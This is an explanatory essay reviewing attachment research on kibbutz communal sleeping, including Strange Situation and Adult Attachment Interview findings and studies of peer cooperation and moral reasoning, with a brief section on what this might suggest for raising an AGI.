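# Raising children with rotating or collective caregivers, and what it suggests for raising an AGI

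## What does it mean to be raised by rotating or collective caregivers?

A child has collective caregivers when several people share the daily work of looking after it, and rotating caregivers when the people who do that work keep changing. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a nine-month-old girl's parents, grandmother, aunt, teenage cousin and neighbour all feed, carry and comfort her. Her care is collective but doesn't rotate, because she has known all six since birth and will very probably still have them next year. A boy of the same age lives in a residential home, where one member of staff at a time looks after his group and each shift brings somebody else, often somebody he has never seen. He has one caregiver at a time, like a baby at home alone with its mother, but over a month he may have had thirty, and he knows none of them well.

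It takes at least five features to describe such arrangements. The *number of caregivers* is how many people look after a child during the same period. *Turnover* is how often new caregivers replace them. *Consistency* is whether the same familiar caregivers are available from one day to the next. Low turnover does not guarantee consistency, since a home can keep the same staff for a decade and still schedule them so that a child never knows who will come at night. *Sensitivity* is how well a caregiver notices, understands and promptly answers a child's signals. *Coordination* is whether the caregivers share their knowledge of the child and expect the same things of the child. A *continuous caregiver* is someone who looks after the same child, day after day, for years, as several people do for the girl and no one does for the boy.

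Much of the evidence comes from the Israeli kibbutz, a cooperative community of typically 400 to 900 people. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reviews its methods of child care. Professional caregivers called metaplot (singular metapelet) look after the infants in a children's house by day. For decades most kibbutzim also practised communal sleeping, in which children spent the night in the children's house, away from their parents, while two watchwomen on a weekly rota covered every child under 12. The table compares kibbutzim with and without communal sleeping to four other arrangements. Its entries are typical patterns, and individual families, camps and institutions vary.

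| Arrangement | Number of caregivers | Turnover | Consistency | Sensitivity | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear family | One or two, perhaps with a sitter or day care | Very low | High | Varies with the parents | Usually close |
| Forager camp | Many: mother, relatives, neighbours | Low, though families move between camps | High | Usually high | Close; caregivers live within sight of one another |
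| Kibbutz, home sleeping | Parents and a few metaplot, about one to three infants | None for parents; a quarter to a third of metaplot a year | High by day and night | Good | Close; parents and metaplot meet daily |
| Kibbutz, communal sleeping | The same, plus the night watchwomen | The same by day; weekly change at night | High by day, low at night | Good by day, poor at night | Close by day, thin at night |
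| Shift-staffed orphanage | Few at a time, many over a week | High | Low | Often low; many children to each adult | Often weak |
| Successive foster homes | One or two at a time | Complete at every move | High within a home, broken by each move | Varies with the home | Weak between one home and the next |

The forager child has many caregivers and loses few of them, while the foster child has few and loses them all at once, so research that only counts caregivers would misjudge both. The orphanage scores badly on nearly everything, so harm is easiest to find there but its cause is hardest to identify. The two kibbutz rows differ mainly in their nighttime arrangements, a difference researchers have given a lot of weight.

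### Attachment in the first year

Most of this research concerns attachment, a child's lasting tie to a particular person, from whom it seeks comfort when distressed. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, developed attachment theory, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth supplied much of its early evidence. Bowlby argued that evolution has given infants a bias to become attached to a protective adult. Ainsworth (1979) pointed out in *Infant—Mother Attachment* that this adult can be anyone who acts as the principal caregiver, not just the natural mother.

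An attachment takes most of a year to form. In the first weeks a baby accepts comfort from almost anyone. Over the next months it learns to tell people apart and settles more readily with those it knows. From around seven months it seeks out particular people, follows them, and often protests when they leave. Ainsworth, following the psychologist Rudolph Schaffer, considered a baby attached to someone once it no longer treated that person as interchangeable with anybody else. When she wrote, nobody had established how much contact this requires, but she thought that a baby who has too little interaction with any one caregiver may form no attachment. The boy in the residential home is at risk of this, however many hours of care he receives in total.

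Bowlby used the word *monotropy* for the infant's tendency to favour one main figure. Ainsworth wrote that a baby can have several attachment figures, and that many readers were mistaken in taking Bowlby to mean it could attach itself only to its mother. She added that a baby picks these figures selectively from the people it knows, and that no researcher had observed an infant with many attachment figures. The baby may enjoy and draw security from all of them, but it is likely to show a clear preference when ill, tired or under stress.

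It is less certain how much weight the ranking deserves. *Attachment Goes to Court* (Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement by seventy researchers and practitioners, advises family courts to consider the child's need for familiar, non-abusive caregivers, the value of continuity in good-enough care, and the benefits of a network of attachment relationships. It also points out that early studies typically examined only the parent who stayed at home, usually the mother, which probably made the theory seem to favour a single "psychological parent". Studies that tested infants with only one person could not detect their attachments to anyone else.

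Ainsworth linked the quality of a baby's attachment, as distinct from whether it had one, to its mother's sensitivity. Her *Maternal Sensitivity Scales* (1969) break sensitivity into four components: being aware of the baby's signals, interpreting them accurately, responding appropriately, and responding promptly. In her home observations, mothers of securely attached babies had scored higher on such measures throughout the first year. Within her sample, the way a mother held her baby also mattered more than how much she held it. Ainsworth explained the link with sensitivity by what babies learn to expect. A baby whose mother responds fittingly to its signals gradually forms a "working model" of her as accessible and responsive, whereas a baby whose mother ignores its signals, or responds late or inappropriately, does not know what to expect of her.

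Two of the four components are harder for a newcomer. A nurse on her first shift can be kind and quick and still misread a cry that the child's grandmother would recognise. Turnover may therefore lower sensitivity even if caregivers care just as much, which is one reason the effects of turnover and sensitivity are so hard to separate. Babies also play a part. Ainsworth cited two studies suggesting that some anxiously attached infants had been constitutionally "difficult" as newborns.

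### The Strange Situation

The standard measure of attachment in infancy is the Strange Situation, a laboratory test that classifies an infant's attachment by its response to brief separations and reunions. Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton (1969), in *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds*, used it with 56 mother-infant pairs, all the babies being just under a year old. The room held some toys, a chair for the mother and a chair for a stranger. There are eight episodes, most of them three minutes long:

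1. Mother and baby come into the room.
2. The mother puts the baby down facing the toys and sits without joining in, so that the baby is free to explore.
3. A woman whom the baby does not know enters. She sits quietly for a minute, talks to the mother for a minute, then approaches the baby and offers it a toy.
4. The mother slips out. If the baby goes on playing, the stranger leaves it to play; if it cries, she tries to distract or comfort it.
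5. The mother returns and pauses near the door, to give the baby time to react, while the stranger leaves. Once the baby is playing again, the mother says "bye-bye" and goes.
6. The baby is alone.
7. The stranger returns and again takes her cue from the baby.
8. The mother returns.

The stress rises from one episode to the next. A baby at ease tends to explore, and an alarmed one tends to seek its attachment figure, so the procedure first encourages the baby to play with the toys and then, in steps, to seek its mother. Ainsworth and colleagues at first sorted babies largely by how upset they became when their mothers left, but later sorted them by how they behaved at the two reunions, which seemed to reveal more about the relationship. Whether a baby cries or stays calm when its mother leaves is therefore not a sign of how securely attached it is.

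Secure infants greet the returning mother and approach her or try to engage her. Whether or not they have cried, they clearly prefer her to the stranger. Avoidant infants ignore the mother, turn away or walk past her, and treat the stranger in much the same way. Ambivalent infants, often called resistant, want contact but also fight it. They may cling to the mother and also push her away, kick her or throw down the toy she offers. Mary Main and Judith Solomon later described a disorganised class, for infants who show brief, odd behaviour, such as freezing halfway towards the parent, which suggests that their usual strategy has broken down.

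The best source for typical rates is *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering 20,720 parent-child pairs. Of the infants, 51.6 per cent were classed as secure, 14.7 per cent as avoidant, 10.2 per cent as resistant and 23.5 per cent as disorganised. These rates did not differ between mothers and fathers. Disorganised attachment was more common among maltreated children and those adopted from foster or institutional care. Older studies, including the main ones on kibbutzim, used only the first three classes. The usual secure share in such studies is higher, at 65 to 70 per cent according to Aviezer and colleagues, so kibbutz figures are best compared with that range.

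Child & Family Blog's *Global Collaboration on Attachment Theory* explains that coders rate an attachment as secure or insecure, not as strong or weak. An avoidant infant is therefore still attached. The rating applies to one relationship, and the same baby can be secure with its father and ambivalent with its mother, so researchers studying shared care repeat the procedure with each caregiver in turn. For the boy in the residential home, it is not obvious which caregivers should take part.

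The Strange Situation procedure takes about 20 minutes, which explains much of its popularity. Ainsworth meant it to supplement long observation at home, and *Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure* (van Rosmalen, van der Veer and van der Horst, 2015) reports that she later regretted that so many researchers used it alone. The paper adds that forty years of research have given only mixed support to the strong claims once made that attachment stays stable over time, shapes later development, and has maternal sensitivity as its most important source.

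### The Adult Attachment Interview

Attachment tests designed for infants don't suit adults, so studies of grown-up kibbutz children and of parents use the Adult Attachment Interview, which dates from 1985. It is an hour of semi-structured questions about a person's childhood experiences with caregivers and how these may have shaped the person. Bakermans-Kranenburg, Dagan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Celebrating more than 26,000 adult attachment interviews* that trained coders attend mainly to how coherently people talk, and do not take the content at face value. Secure-autonomous speakers give a balanced, coherent account, even of a hard childhood. Dismissing speakers idealise their past or "forget" its bad parts. Preoccupied speakers get lost in old grievances. Unresolved speakers become confused when they talk about a loss or other trauma. Among North American mothers without clinical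 problems or special risks, 53 per cent are secure, 22 per cent dismissing, 8 per cent preoccupied and 17 per cent unresolved.

The interview is laborious, so Main tried to replace it with a questionnaire. This failed in student samples at Berkeley and Leiden, probably in part because dismissing people describe their histories too favourably and preoccupied people too unfavourably. The interview's coding avoids some of that bias, but a secure classification records only how an adult now thinks and speaks about childhood. A historian cannot use it to find out who came when that adult cried at night in 1955.

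### What the measures leave out

Neither instrument measures how children get on with each other, whether they share and cooperate, or how they judge right and wrong. These are large omissions for studying collective upbringing, because the founders of the kibbutzim wanted children who would put the group before themselves, and kibbutz educators regarded life among peers from an early age as training in sharing and consideration for others. We can't tell from an attachment score whether they succeeded. Ainsworth did report that securely attached one-year-olds were later more cooperative with adults and more sympathetic towards peers than anxiously attached ones. But those children were raised by their families, and the correlation may not hold for children who have spent every day since infancy with the same few age-mates.

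The other difficulty is that researchers cannot ethically assign babies at random to grow up in an orphanage. The few randomised trials instead assign an improvement, such as a foster family for a child already in an institution. Nearly all other studies are quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers compare groups that history, policy or parents' choices have placed in different care arrangements. Children in orphanages, for example, may also differ from other children in their health, in what they went through before birth, and in the circumstances that led their parents to give them up.

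The kibbutzim offer a cleaner comparison. In *Attachment in context* (1994), van IJzendoorn argued that their retreat from communal sleeping amounted to a natural experiment. He and his colleagues observed 23 mother-infant pairs from kibbutzim with communal sleeping and 25 from kibbutzim where infants slept at home. The groups were similar in the infants' temperament, the mothers' anxiety about separation, the way mother and infant played, and daytime conditions in the children's house. But each kibbutz had chosen its own sleeping arrangement, and Aviezer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice was correlated with political ideology and with how permissive parents and metaplot (caregivers) were. The similarities between the groups therefore make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

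### Why the question arises for AI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. The idea returns in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Anyone who proposes a childhood for an AGI has to say who would raise it. It would probably be raised by teams of developers, whose members come and go, and a great many users, each with a small part, rather than by one devoted person over many years. In turnover and consistency, that is closer to the boy's situation than to the girl's.

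## What did sleeping away from their parents do to kibbutz infants?

One of the kibbutz founders' earliest reasons for raising children together was to keep them alive. Aviezer and colleagues describe remote settlements on barren land where the adults lived in tents and rationed their own food, while the children had the only brick building and never went hungry. The founders also wanted to get rid of the patriarchal Eastern European Jewish family, in which wives depended on their husbands for money and parents had absolute authority over children. If the community fed, washed and taught the children, women could work as men did. According to Carmon (2017), the founders expected trained caregivers to educate children better than parents could, and expected both parents and children to become less selfish. They also expected growing up in a group to prepare children for communal life.

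Kibbutz educators later also used psychoanalysis to justify having children sleep away from their parents. They adopted the idea from Freud's followers that conflict with parents makes children ill, and concluded that a child would do better with two emotional centres, the parents' home and the children's house. They also thought sleeping apart would spare children the sight of their parents having sex, and some of the rivalry with parents that Freud called the Oedipus complex.

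### A day and a night in the children's house

The regime softened considerably over the decades. Before the 1940s, metaplot (caregivers) with hospital training kept the infants' houses almost sterile, fed babies by the clock and restricted parents' visits. Two or three metaplot looked after 12 to 18 children. Some kibbutzim kept strict feeding times much longer. Nancy Peled raised her own children at Kibbutz Hazorea and later studied mothers there. Her study, *Bringing the Children Home*, describes how her sister-in-law stood crying outside the baby house while her hungry first-born cried inside, because she couldn't go in until feeding time.

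By the 1980s, when researchers made the key observations, a baby spent about its first three months at home. When its mother returned to work part-time, the baby joined an infants' house, typically with five other infants and two metaplot (caregivers), and its mother came in to feed it. Since the early 1960s, mothers had also visited the children's house daily for what people jokingly called the "love hour". As mothers worked longer days, the metaplot took over more of the care. By the second year, they cared for the child about nine hours a day, six days a week. In the middle of that year, the child moved to a toddler group of 10 to 12, still with one adult to every three children. From four until eight in the evening, the child was with its parents, both of whom kept those hours free.

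At eight o'clock, children in one kind of kibbutz stayed with their families. In the other kind, parents took their child back to the children's house and put it to bed in a room with two or three other children. A parent or metapelet stayed until the night watchwomen took over. A metapelet with children of her own had to settle them quickly in their own house, then hurry off to put her group to bed.

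At Hazorea the two watchwomen worked from ten at night until six in the morning, listening through intercoms in a central office and walking round all the houses once an hour. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1997), in *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment*, count about 50 women on a kibbutz's weekly rota, each serving roughly once every six months. In a community of a few hundred people they were rarely complete strangers, but an infant had no lasting tie to any of them. If a watchwoman at Hazorea couldn't comfort a child, she could call the parents, by walkie-talkie and later by telephone. Peled had asked the watchwomen to call her whenever one of her children woke.

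Many societies share the daytime care of infants, but the kibbutz practice of having them sleep away from their parents was unusual. Aviezer and colleagues cite a worldwide sample of 183 societies, none of which did this. Daytime care on the kibbutz had a weakness too, which was turnover. A 1969 survey of all the movement's caregivers found that kibbutzim lost a quarter to a third of their metaplot each year, with the highest turnover in toddler groups and the lowest in infant groups. But kibbutzim where children slept at home also relied on metaplot, so daytime turnover is a poor explanation for any difference between them and the kibbutzim where children slept communally.

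### What the Strange Situation showed

Two earlier teams had watched how kibbutz children behaved when their mothers left, but neither could apply the full coding of the Strange Situation. Abraham Sagi, Michael Lamb and colleagues did so in a 1985 study. They observed 85 communally sleeping infants with their mothers, fathers and metaplot on separate occasions. Aviezer and colleagues report that 59 per cent of the infants were secure with their mothers, 67 per cent with their fathers and 53 per cent with a metapelet. Of 36 infants in Israeli city day care, 75 per cent were secure with their mothers.

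The city infants also spent their days in group care, so the 16-point gap between 59 and 75 per cent raised the suspicion that the kibbutz infants' trouble came from sleeping away from their parents. The gap is weak evidence by itself, because with samples of this size a rough 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 2 points in the opposite direction to 34 points in the observed one. Cities and kibbutzim also differ in many ways besides where babies sleep.

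*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) therefore compared kibbutzim with other kibbutzim. The study, introduced in the previous section, included 23 infants who slept communally and 25 who slept at home. The researchers drew each baby at random from a different infants' house so that no single house or metapelet could sway the result. All the babies were healthy, born at full term, and between 14 and 22 months old.

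To check that the groups were alike, the team also asked mothers about their age, education, work and opinion of the infants' house, and about the baby's illnesses and hospital stays. They filmed each mother for about ten minutes as she taught her child a game that was slightly too hard for it, and scored her sensitivity. In the infants' houses, observers noted what the metaplot did during meals, play and bedtime. The only reliable difference between the groups was that mothers whose babies slept at home had gone away without them more often, for an average total of about four and a half days, compared with less than two days for the communal mothers. Within the sample, these separations had no detectable relation to security, which is evidence against the idea that the home-sleeping babies were calmer in the test because they were used to being left.

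Three of the researchers coded the films without knowing where each baby slept. They first used the original three attachment classes, and two of them then agreed on a second coding that added the disorganised class.

| Classification | Communal sleeping (23 infants) | Home sleeping (25 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| *Three classes* | | |
| Secure | 11 (48%) | 20 (80%) |
| Ambivalent | 12 (52%) | 5 (20%) |
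| Avoidant | 0 | 0 |
| *Four classes* | | |
| Secure | 6 (26%) | 15 (60%) |
| Ambivalent | 7 (30%) | 2 (8%) |
| Avoidant | 0 | 0 |
| Disorganised | 10 (43%) | 8 (32%) |

In the three-class coding, the difference in security is 80 minus 48, or 32 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 25 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 23), or about 0.13 (13 points), which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 58 points. If the sleeping arrangement caused the difference, it could have made as few as one infant in sixteen insecure, or more than half of them. The interval would have included zero if the coders had judged two more communal infants secure. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, especially as the 1985 figures point in the same direction, but its size is very uncertain.

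### Good days and strange nights

Sagi and colleagues explain the result by the contrast between day and night. Infants in the communal group cried about ten times a week at night. A mother who came promptly at five in the afternoon did not come when her baby woke at three in the morning. Instead, a woman might arrive from another building after some delay. Infants of that age are often afraid of unfamiliar people, so her arrival could add to the baby's distress. To the baby, its mother was very responsive for part of every day and absent when it was most frightened. Attachment researchers associate this kind of unpredictability with ambivalence, in which the baby wants its mother but can't rely on her.

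The explanation accounts for a puzzling result. The mothers in the two groups were equally sensitive in the play session, and according to attachment theory sensitive mothers should have secure infants. Sagi and colleagues reply that a pleasant game puts no strain on the relationship, whereas the Strange Situation does. They also had to explain why long hospital stays don't seem to do the same damage. They suggest that parents regard a hospital stay as an emergency and make up for it, often by sleeping in the child's room, whereas people in a kibbutz considered nights apart ordinary and saw no need to make up for them.

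But this account doesn't easily explain the results for fathers and metaplot. They were as absent at night as the mothers, yet the 1985 infants were secure with their fathers about as often as infants elsewhere, and secure with their metaplot about as often as Dutch and American children with professional caregivers. Perhaps a baby expects its mother in particular to come at night. Or perhaps the difference is chance, since the gap between the 59 per cent of infants secure with their mothers and the 67 per cent secure with their fathers is small. A more direct test would be to check whether the infants who woke and cried most were also the least secure.

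### Other explanations

Kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping may have attracted or produced a different sort of parent. Sagi and colleagues respond that all the kibbutzim with communal sleeping in their sample voted to end the practice between eight months and two years after the observations. For many, the main obstacle had been the cost of enlarging family homes. This makes it hard to argue that their members cared less about children. It also means the researchers observed communal sleeping in its last years, when many parents may already have wanted their babies home. The arrangement might have worked differently in 1950, among people who believed in it.

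The differences in politics and strictness between the kibbutz movements are harder to dismiss, and Aviezer and colleagues add that the metapelet had more influence where children slept communally. No study separated the effects of these differences from the effects of sleeping away from parents. The matching helps, but with 23 infants in one group and 25 in the other, a test can easily miss a moderate difference in temperament or mothering, so finding no significant difference doesn't mean the groups were the same.

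Disorganised infants made up 43 per cent of the communal group and 32 per cent of the home-sleeping group, when the usual share is about 24 per cent. Communal sleeping can't be the main reason, since the rate was high in both groups. Sagi and colleagues mention the stress and hardship of many Israeli families' lives but consider it too early to say more. Even with disorganised infants counted as a fourth class, the home-sleeping infants were more than twice as likely to be secure. The clearest excess in the communal group was of ambivalent infants, seven against two. But ambivalence isn't specific to infants who sleep away from their parents, because it was also the more common form of insecurity among infants in Israeli towns, who slept at home.

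The Strange Situation is meant to be mildly stressful, but many kibbutz babies found it much more distressing than that. In *Relations between strange situation behavior and stranger sociability among infants* (1986), Sagi, Lamb and Gardner observed 86 kibbutz infants and had to cut many of the sessions short. The infants in those sessions had usually been very wary of strangers beforehand, and coders usually classified them as ambivalent or placed them in the clingiest subgroup of the secure class. The researchers concluded that fear of strangers may sometimes determine the classification, rather than the other way round. In 1994, Sagi and colleagues cited this study as support for the test, which seems to overstate how well it supports the test. They also cited several meta-analyses that found the procedure valid across cultures, which are stronger evidence.

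The home-sleeping group is a better answer to this objection. Those infants also lived in small communities, and 80 per cent of them were secure, so shyness common to all kibbutz infants can't explain the gap. Shyness could explain it only if communal sleeping itself made infants shy, which is conceivable, since someone other than their parents came when they cried at night. In that case the nights did affect the infants, but "insecure attachment to the mother" would be a misleading name for the effect.

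### Mothers and infants who didn't match

In most populations, a mother's state of mind about attachment predicts whether her baby is securely attached. Across 18 studies, about 75 per cent of mother-infant pairs matched, meaning both were secure or both were insecure. In their 1997 paper, Sagi and colleagues gave the Adult Attachment Interview to the mothers from the earlier comparison. In the home-sleeping kibbutzim, 19 of 25 pairs matched (76 per cent), but in the communal ones only 8 of 20 did (40 per cent). These figures measure agreement between mother and infant, whereas the earlier figures of 80 per cent for home-sleeping and 48 per cent for communal kibbutzim measure how many infants were secure.

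The share of mothers who were secure was similar in the two groups, at 72 per cent in the home-sleeping group and 65 per cent in the communal group. But 16 of the 18 secure mothers in the home-sleeping group had a secure infant, compared with only 6 of the 13 in the communal group. Among the insecure mothers, seven in each group, infants who slept at home had no visible advantage.

The researchers say their data do not confirm that inconsistent care explains this pattern, though it is what one would expect if the nights undid the work of good mothers. In the communal group, the match between mother and infant was no better than random. Because most mothers and most infants were secure, about 63 per cent of the home-sleeping pairs and 52 per cent of the communal pairs would have matched by chance, so even the home-sleeping group's 76 per cent reflects only a modest link. The difference between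 the groups had a probability of 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Three mothers refused the interview, and a comparison of the two papers' counts shows that all three lived in communal kibbutzim and had insecure infants. Depending on their answers, the communal match rate could have been anything from 35 to 48 per cent.

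Two other studies point the same way. In *Emotional availability and attachment representations in kibbutz infants and their mothers* (1999), Aviezer and colleagues rated 48 mother-infant pairs for emotional availability, a measure similar to maternal sensitivity that also covers the baby's responses. Overall, pairs with a secure infant or a secure mother scored higher. The researchers suggest only that these links may have broken down under communal sleeping. *Attachments in a multiple-caregiver and multiple-infant environment* (1995) reports something similar for metaplot. Two infants with the same metapelet tended to form the same kind of attachment to her, which suggests that her way of caring shaped it, but this held only in home-sleeping kibbutzim and only if she stayed with them beyond the first year. A caregiver's daytime behaviour seems to have predicted less about a baby's attachment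 when a rota of adults looked after the baby at night.

### How the children slept

Aviezer and colleagues describe two studies that measured the children's nights more directly, using actigraphs, small sensors that record movement during sleep. In one, the longest stretch of unbroken sleep was longer for children at home than for children in communal dormitories. In the other, R. Epstein measured kibbutz children aged one to six while they still slept in the children's house, and again a year later when they slept at home. In the children's house, they were asleep for a low proportion of the sleep period. At home, this proportion rose to about the level of children who had always lived with their families, even though many of the kibbutz children now lived in cramped homes that had not yet been enlarged.

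Epstein followed the same children, so differences between kibbutzim can't explain the improvement. But the children were a year older and no longer shared a room with a group of age-mates, and either change might explain some of it. Restless sleep also isn't the same as insecure attachment. Still, the studies make it more believable that something was wrong at night. So does the account of Shapira-Berman, a psychoanalyst who grew up in a kibbutz and remembers rich, beautiful days and lonely nights of almost pure terror. Hers is one person's recollection, though, and she came to understand it partly through treating others with similar childhoods.

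### Why the practice ended

Research had little to do with the end of communal sleeping. By the time the 1994 comparison appeared, only 3 of some 260 kibbutzim still practised it. Some members had voiced doubts as early as the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. The movement for change grew in the 1960s and 1970s, when kibbutzim could better afford larger family homes and younger members no longer felt bound by their parents' ideology. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described a 58-year-old mother and her 31-year-old daughter who disagreed about the practice. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* surveyed 40 kibbutz fathers and found that only seven preferred communal sleeping, all of them over 50.

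Women led the campaign, even though the founders had meant to free them from child care. Men never became metaplot (caregivers). Many women, frustrated with the jobs open to them, put their energy into motherhood and wanted more of it. Six of the ten mothers Peled interviewed had been unhappy with communal sleeping or had not thought seriously about it before giving birth. Some used any hint of illness as an excuse to keep a child at home. One was delighted when her fourteen-month-old broke a leg, because the night guard couldn't manage a baby in plaster and the girl came home for three months. The four who supported the system liked having help from experienced caregivers and spending time with their children without chores to do. Peled's sample probably overrepresents contented mothers, because some women who refused to take part later told her that they thought of themselves as bad mothers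 or that their grown children were angry with them.

Communal sleeping ended suddenly at Hazorea in early 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel. The kibbutz sent its children home for safety, and the mothers refused to send them back. Baram, near the Lebanese border, kept its children's houses longest. Its members eventually voted 134 to 27 to close them after two years of pressure, mainly from young mothers, the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents* reported. One of these mothers said she wanted to be at her child's bedside when he cried at night. Members took more than another year to enlarge their homes, and then, according to JTA, 80 children moved in with their parents over a weekend. Carmon dates this to 1997.

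Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002) argue in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* that communal sleeping was predestined to end because it betrayed the attachment needs of most parents and children. The mothers' stories support this, as does the absence of the practice from the other societies in the worldwide sample. But it is easy to call the end predestined in hindsight. The arrangement survived for generations and ended when families could afford bigger homes and had lost some of their faith in the collective. A woman who grew up at Baram told The Independent that the older children there, who had no vote, wanted to stay in the communal houses. She still thought the change was unavoidable, because people don't like to be different from others.

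## How did kibbutz children turn out, among their peers and as adults?

Kibbutz children moved from house to house as they grew, and their metaplot (caregivers) and teachers changed along the way, but their age-mates moved with them. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, explain that each child belonged to a single age group, which stayed the same throughout childhood. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the group took the place of the family of origin because it alone stayed stable. This leaves out the parents, who saw their children every afternoon. But among the people a child spent most of the day with, only the age-mates were almost sure to be there the following year.

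### Toddlers in a group

Observers in the kibbutzim, whose work Aviezer and colleagues review, saw children form ties with their peers from infancy. The anthropologist Melford Spiro watched ten-month-olds who played together so often that they seemed to form a subgroup. Others noticed that infants became distressed when a companion was away. By the end of the first year, infants sought out particular age-mates, especially those who shared their bedroom or whose parents were close to their own. Two-year-olds talked about "we" and "ours" and defended members of their group against children from other groups. These observations differed from the views of psychoanalysts, who used to think that small children competed too fiercely for adults' love to gain anything from group life, and of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought them too self-centred to communicate properly.

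One team studied conflicts in two groups of kibbutz toddlers, who were 20 months old on average. When two toddlers quarrelled, a third sometimes stepped in to mediate, compensate one of them or scold. Ideas of rights and fairness seemed to guide these interventions, although alliances had more influence on who won. The toddlers also adjusted their behaviour to each companion, who usually adjusted in return. This is sophisticated behaviour for children who can barely talk, and the reviewers suggest it depended on the children knowing each other as well as siblings do.

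Compared with city nursery children, kibbutz children coordinated their play more often, competed less and struggled less over toys. They were also more verbally aggressive and less emotionally involved with their companions. Spiro also saw kibbutz children face a good deal of aggression from their peers, and they had nowhere else to go when it happened.

Peers alone don't explain the good behaviour. Metaplot, the children's caregivers, told interviewers that they encouraged children to help one another and share. In one study, kindergarten children helped more if their parents and metaplot had been born on a kibbutz, and shared more if their metaplot had. The researcher attributed these differences to the adults' expectations. Without such adults, a group of children the same age might have learned other habits.

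### Four children and one pen

In 1969 the psychologists Ariella Shapira and Millard Madsen published an experiment that tested cooperation more directly. Four children sat at the corners of a square board. Each held a string that ran through a ring at that corner to a pen in the middle, so a child could pull the pen closer but not push it away. To move it anywhere else, the others had to pull while that child let go. At first, all four children won a prize if the pen crossed all four circles on the paper. Later, each child had their own circle and won a prize only when the pen crossed it.

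Kibbutz and city children both cooperated well while the prizes were shared. Once the prizes became individual, the city children tended to pull against one another, and the pen got stuck. The kibbutz children generally kept cooperating, taking turns so that everyone won something.

The experiment shows that kibbutz children saw, or trusted each other to see, that pulling against one another was pointless. It does not show that they were less selfish, because taking turns was also the best way for each child to win prizes. Kibbutz age-mates have usually known each other since infancy, unlike city classmates, and familiarity might account for part of the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how kibbutz children treat outsiders. The two-year-olds who united against other groups suggest that some of their goodwill was limited to their own group.

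Butler and Ruzany, in *Age and Socialization Effects on the Development of Social Comparison Motives*, asked 208 city and kibbutz children aged four to eight why they looked at what their peers were doing. As city children came to understand that ability is relative to what others can do, their explanations shifted from wanting to learn to wanting to know how they ranked. Kibbutz children came to the same understanding, but their explanations did not shift in this way. This fits kibbutz education's emphasis on cooperative rather than competitive learning.

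### Good company, few confidences

The founders would have been pleased with these results, but perhaps less so with studies of older children's feelings. Those studies led Aviezer and colleagues to describe kibbutz children as combining high sociability with low intimacy. On a test of family relations, kindergartners and school-aged children from kibbutzim with communal sleeping showed less need for emotional closeness. Adolescents put little emotion into the stories they made up about ambiguous pictures.

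Aviezer and colleagues attribute group skills and the capacity for intimacy to different kinds of experience. Children learn to handle a group by living in one, as kibbutz children did. The capacity for intimacy, on this account, depends on secure relationships with responsive adults, which were less common where children slept communally. If so, children who spent their days in the same kind of group but slept at home should have had both advantages. One study found more mature social interaction among toddlers who slept at home than among those who slept communally. The reviewers regard their conclusion as tentative because no study had directly compared family interactions and social skills in the two kinds of kibbutz.

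Crowding may also have made children reserved. In the Hebrew-language study *Communal sleeping, disciplining the body and restraint in expressing emotions*, Palti (2016) cites earlier researchers who argued that people who live so close together and depend on each other so much learn to hold back. Her own interviews show how this could happen at bedtime. Parents often put several children to bed in the same room at the same time, which encouraged everybody to behave alike. A man she calls Shai remembered that his parents said good night and left quickly, while some others stayed to tell stories. A child in his position had good reason not to make a scene in front of the other children.

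A man who grew up in a children's house told the radio broadcaster PRI (2013) that he had learned there to be in a room and yet not be there, by creating a private place for himself. He considered this a useful skill, though a psychologist using a questionnaire about closeness might see it as a deficit.

According to Palti's review, children who slept communally held back both good and bad feelings within the family more than children who slept at home, either on a kibbutz or in a city. This suggests that daytime group life alone did not cause the reserve. The cause could have been the parents' absence at night or the constant presence of other children, since communal sleeping involved both.

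### Many teachers, one ideology

In 1976 the psychologists James Garbarino and Urie Bronfenbrenner suggested that moral judgement matures best when several people or groups with somewhat different expectations raise a child. A girl whose mother, teacher and friends want different things of her has to compare their demands and work out a position of her own, whereas she can just conform if they all want the same thing. The differences must have limits, though, because she has no basis for reasoning if the adults agree on nothing.

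Kibbutz children were raised by several people, but those people had similar expectations of them. Family, metaplot (caregivers), school and the other members all taught the same values, and Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran say this discouraged individual expression. They quote the writer Avraham Balaban, who grew up on a kibbutz and complained that he had to be a socialist at two, and still at ten and fifteen. On Garbarino and Bronfenbrenner's hypothesis, such children should judge moral questions less maturely than city children.

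The evidence mostly goes against this prediction. Ziv, Shulman and Schleifer (1979), in *Moral development*, compared 610 kibbutz and city children in grades 3 to 6 and found no significant difference in their stage of moral judgement, or in the guilt and readiness to confess that they expressed about wrongdoing. City children expressed more fear of the consequences and wanted harsher punishment for the wrongdoer. Kibbutz children therefore seem to have had as much conscience as city children but less fear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely obeyed.

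Fuchs, Eisenberg and colleagues asked third-graders about four situations in which someone needed help (*Kibbutz, Israeli city, and American children's moral reasoning about prosocial moral conflicts*, 1986). Kibbutz, Israeli city and American children reasoned in broadly similar ways. Kibbutz children referred more often to internalised laws and norms, and to the humanity of the person in need, while Israeli city children more often put themselves explicitly in someone else's place. The kibbutz children's answers could reflect mature principles or an ideology they had learned well.

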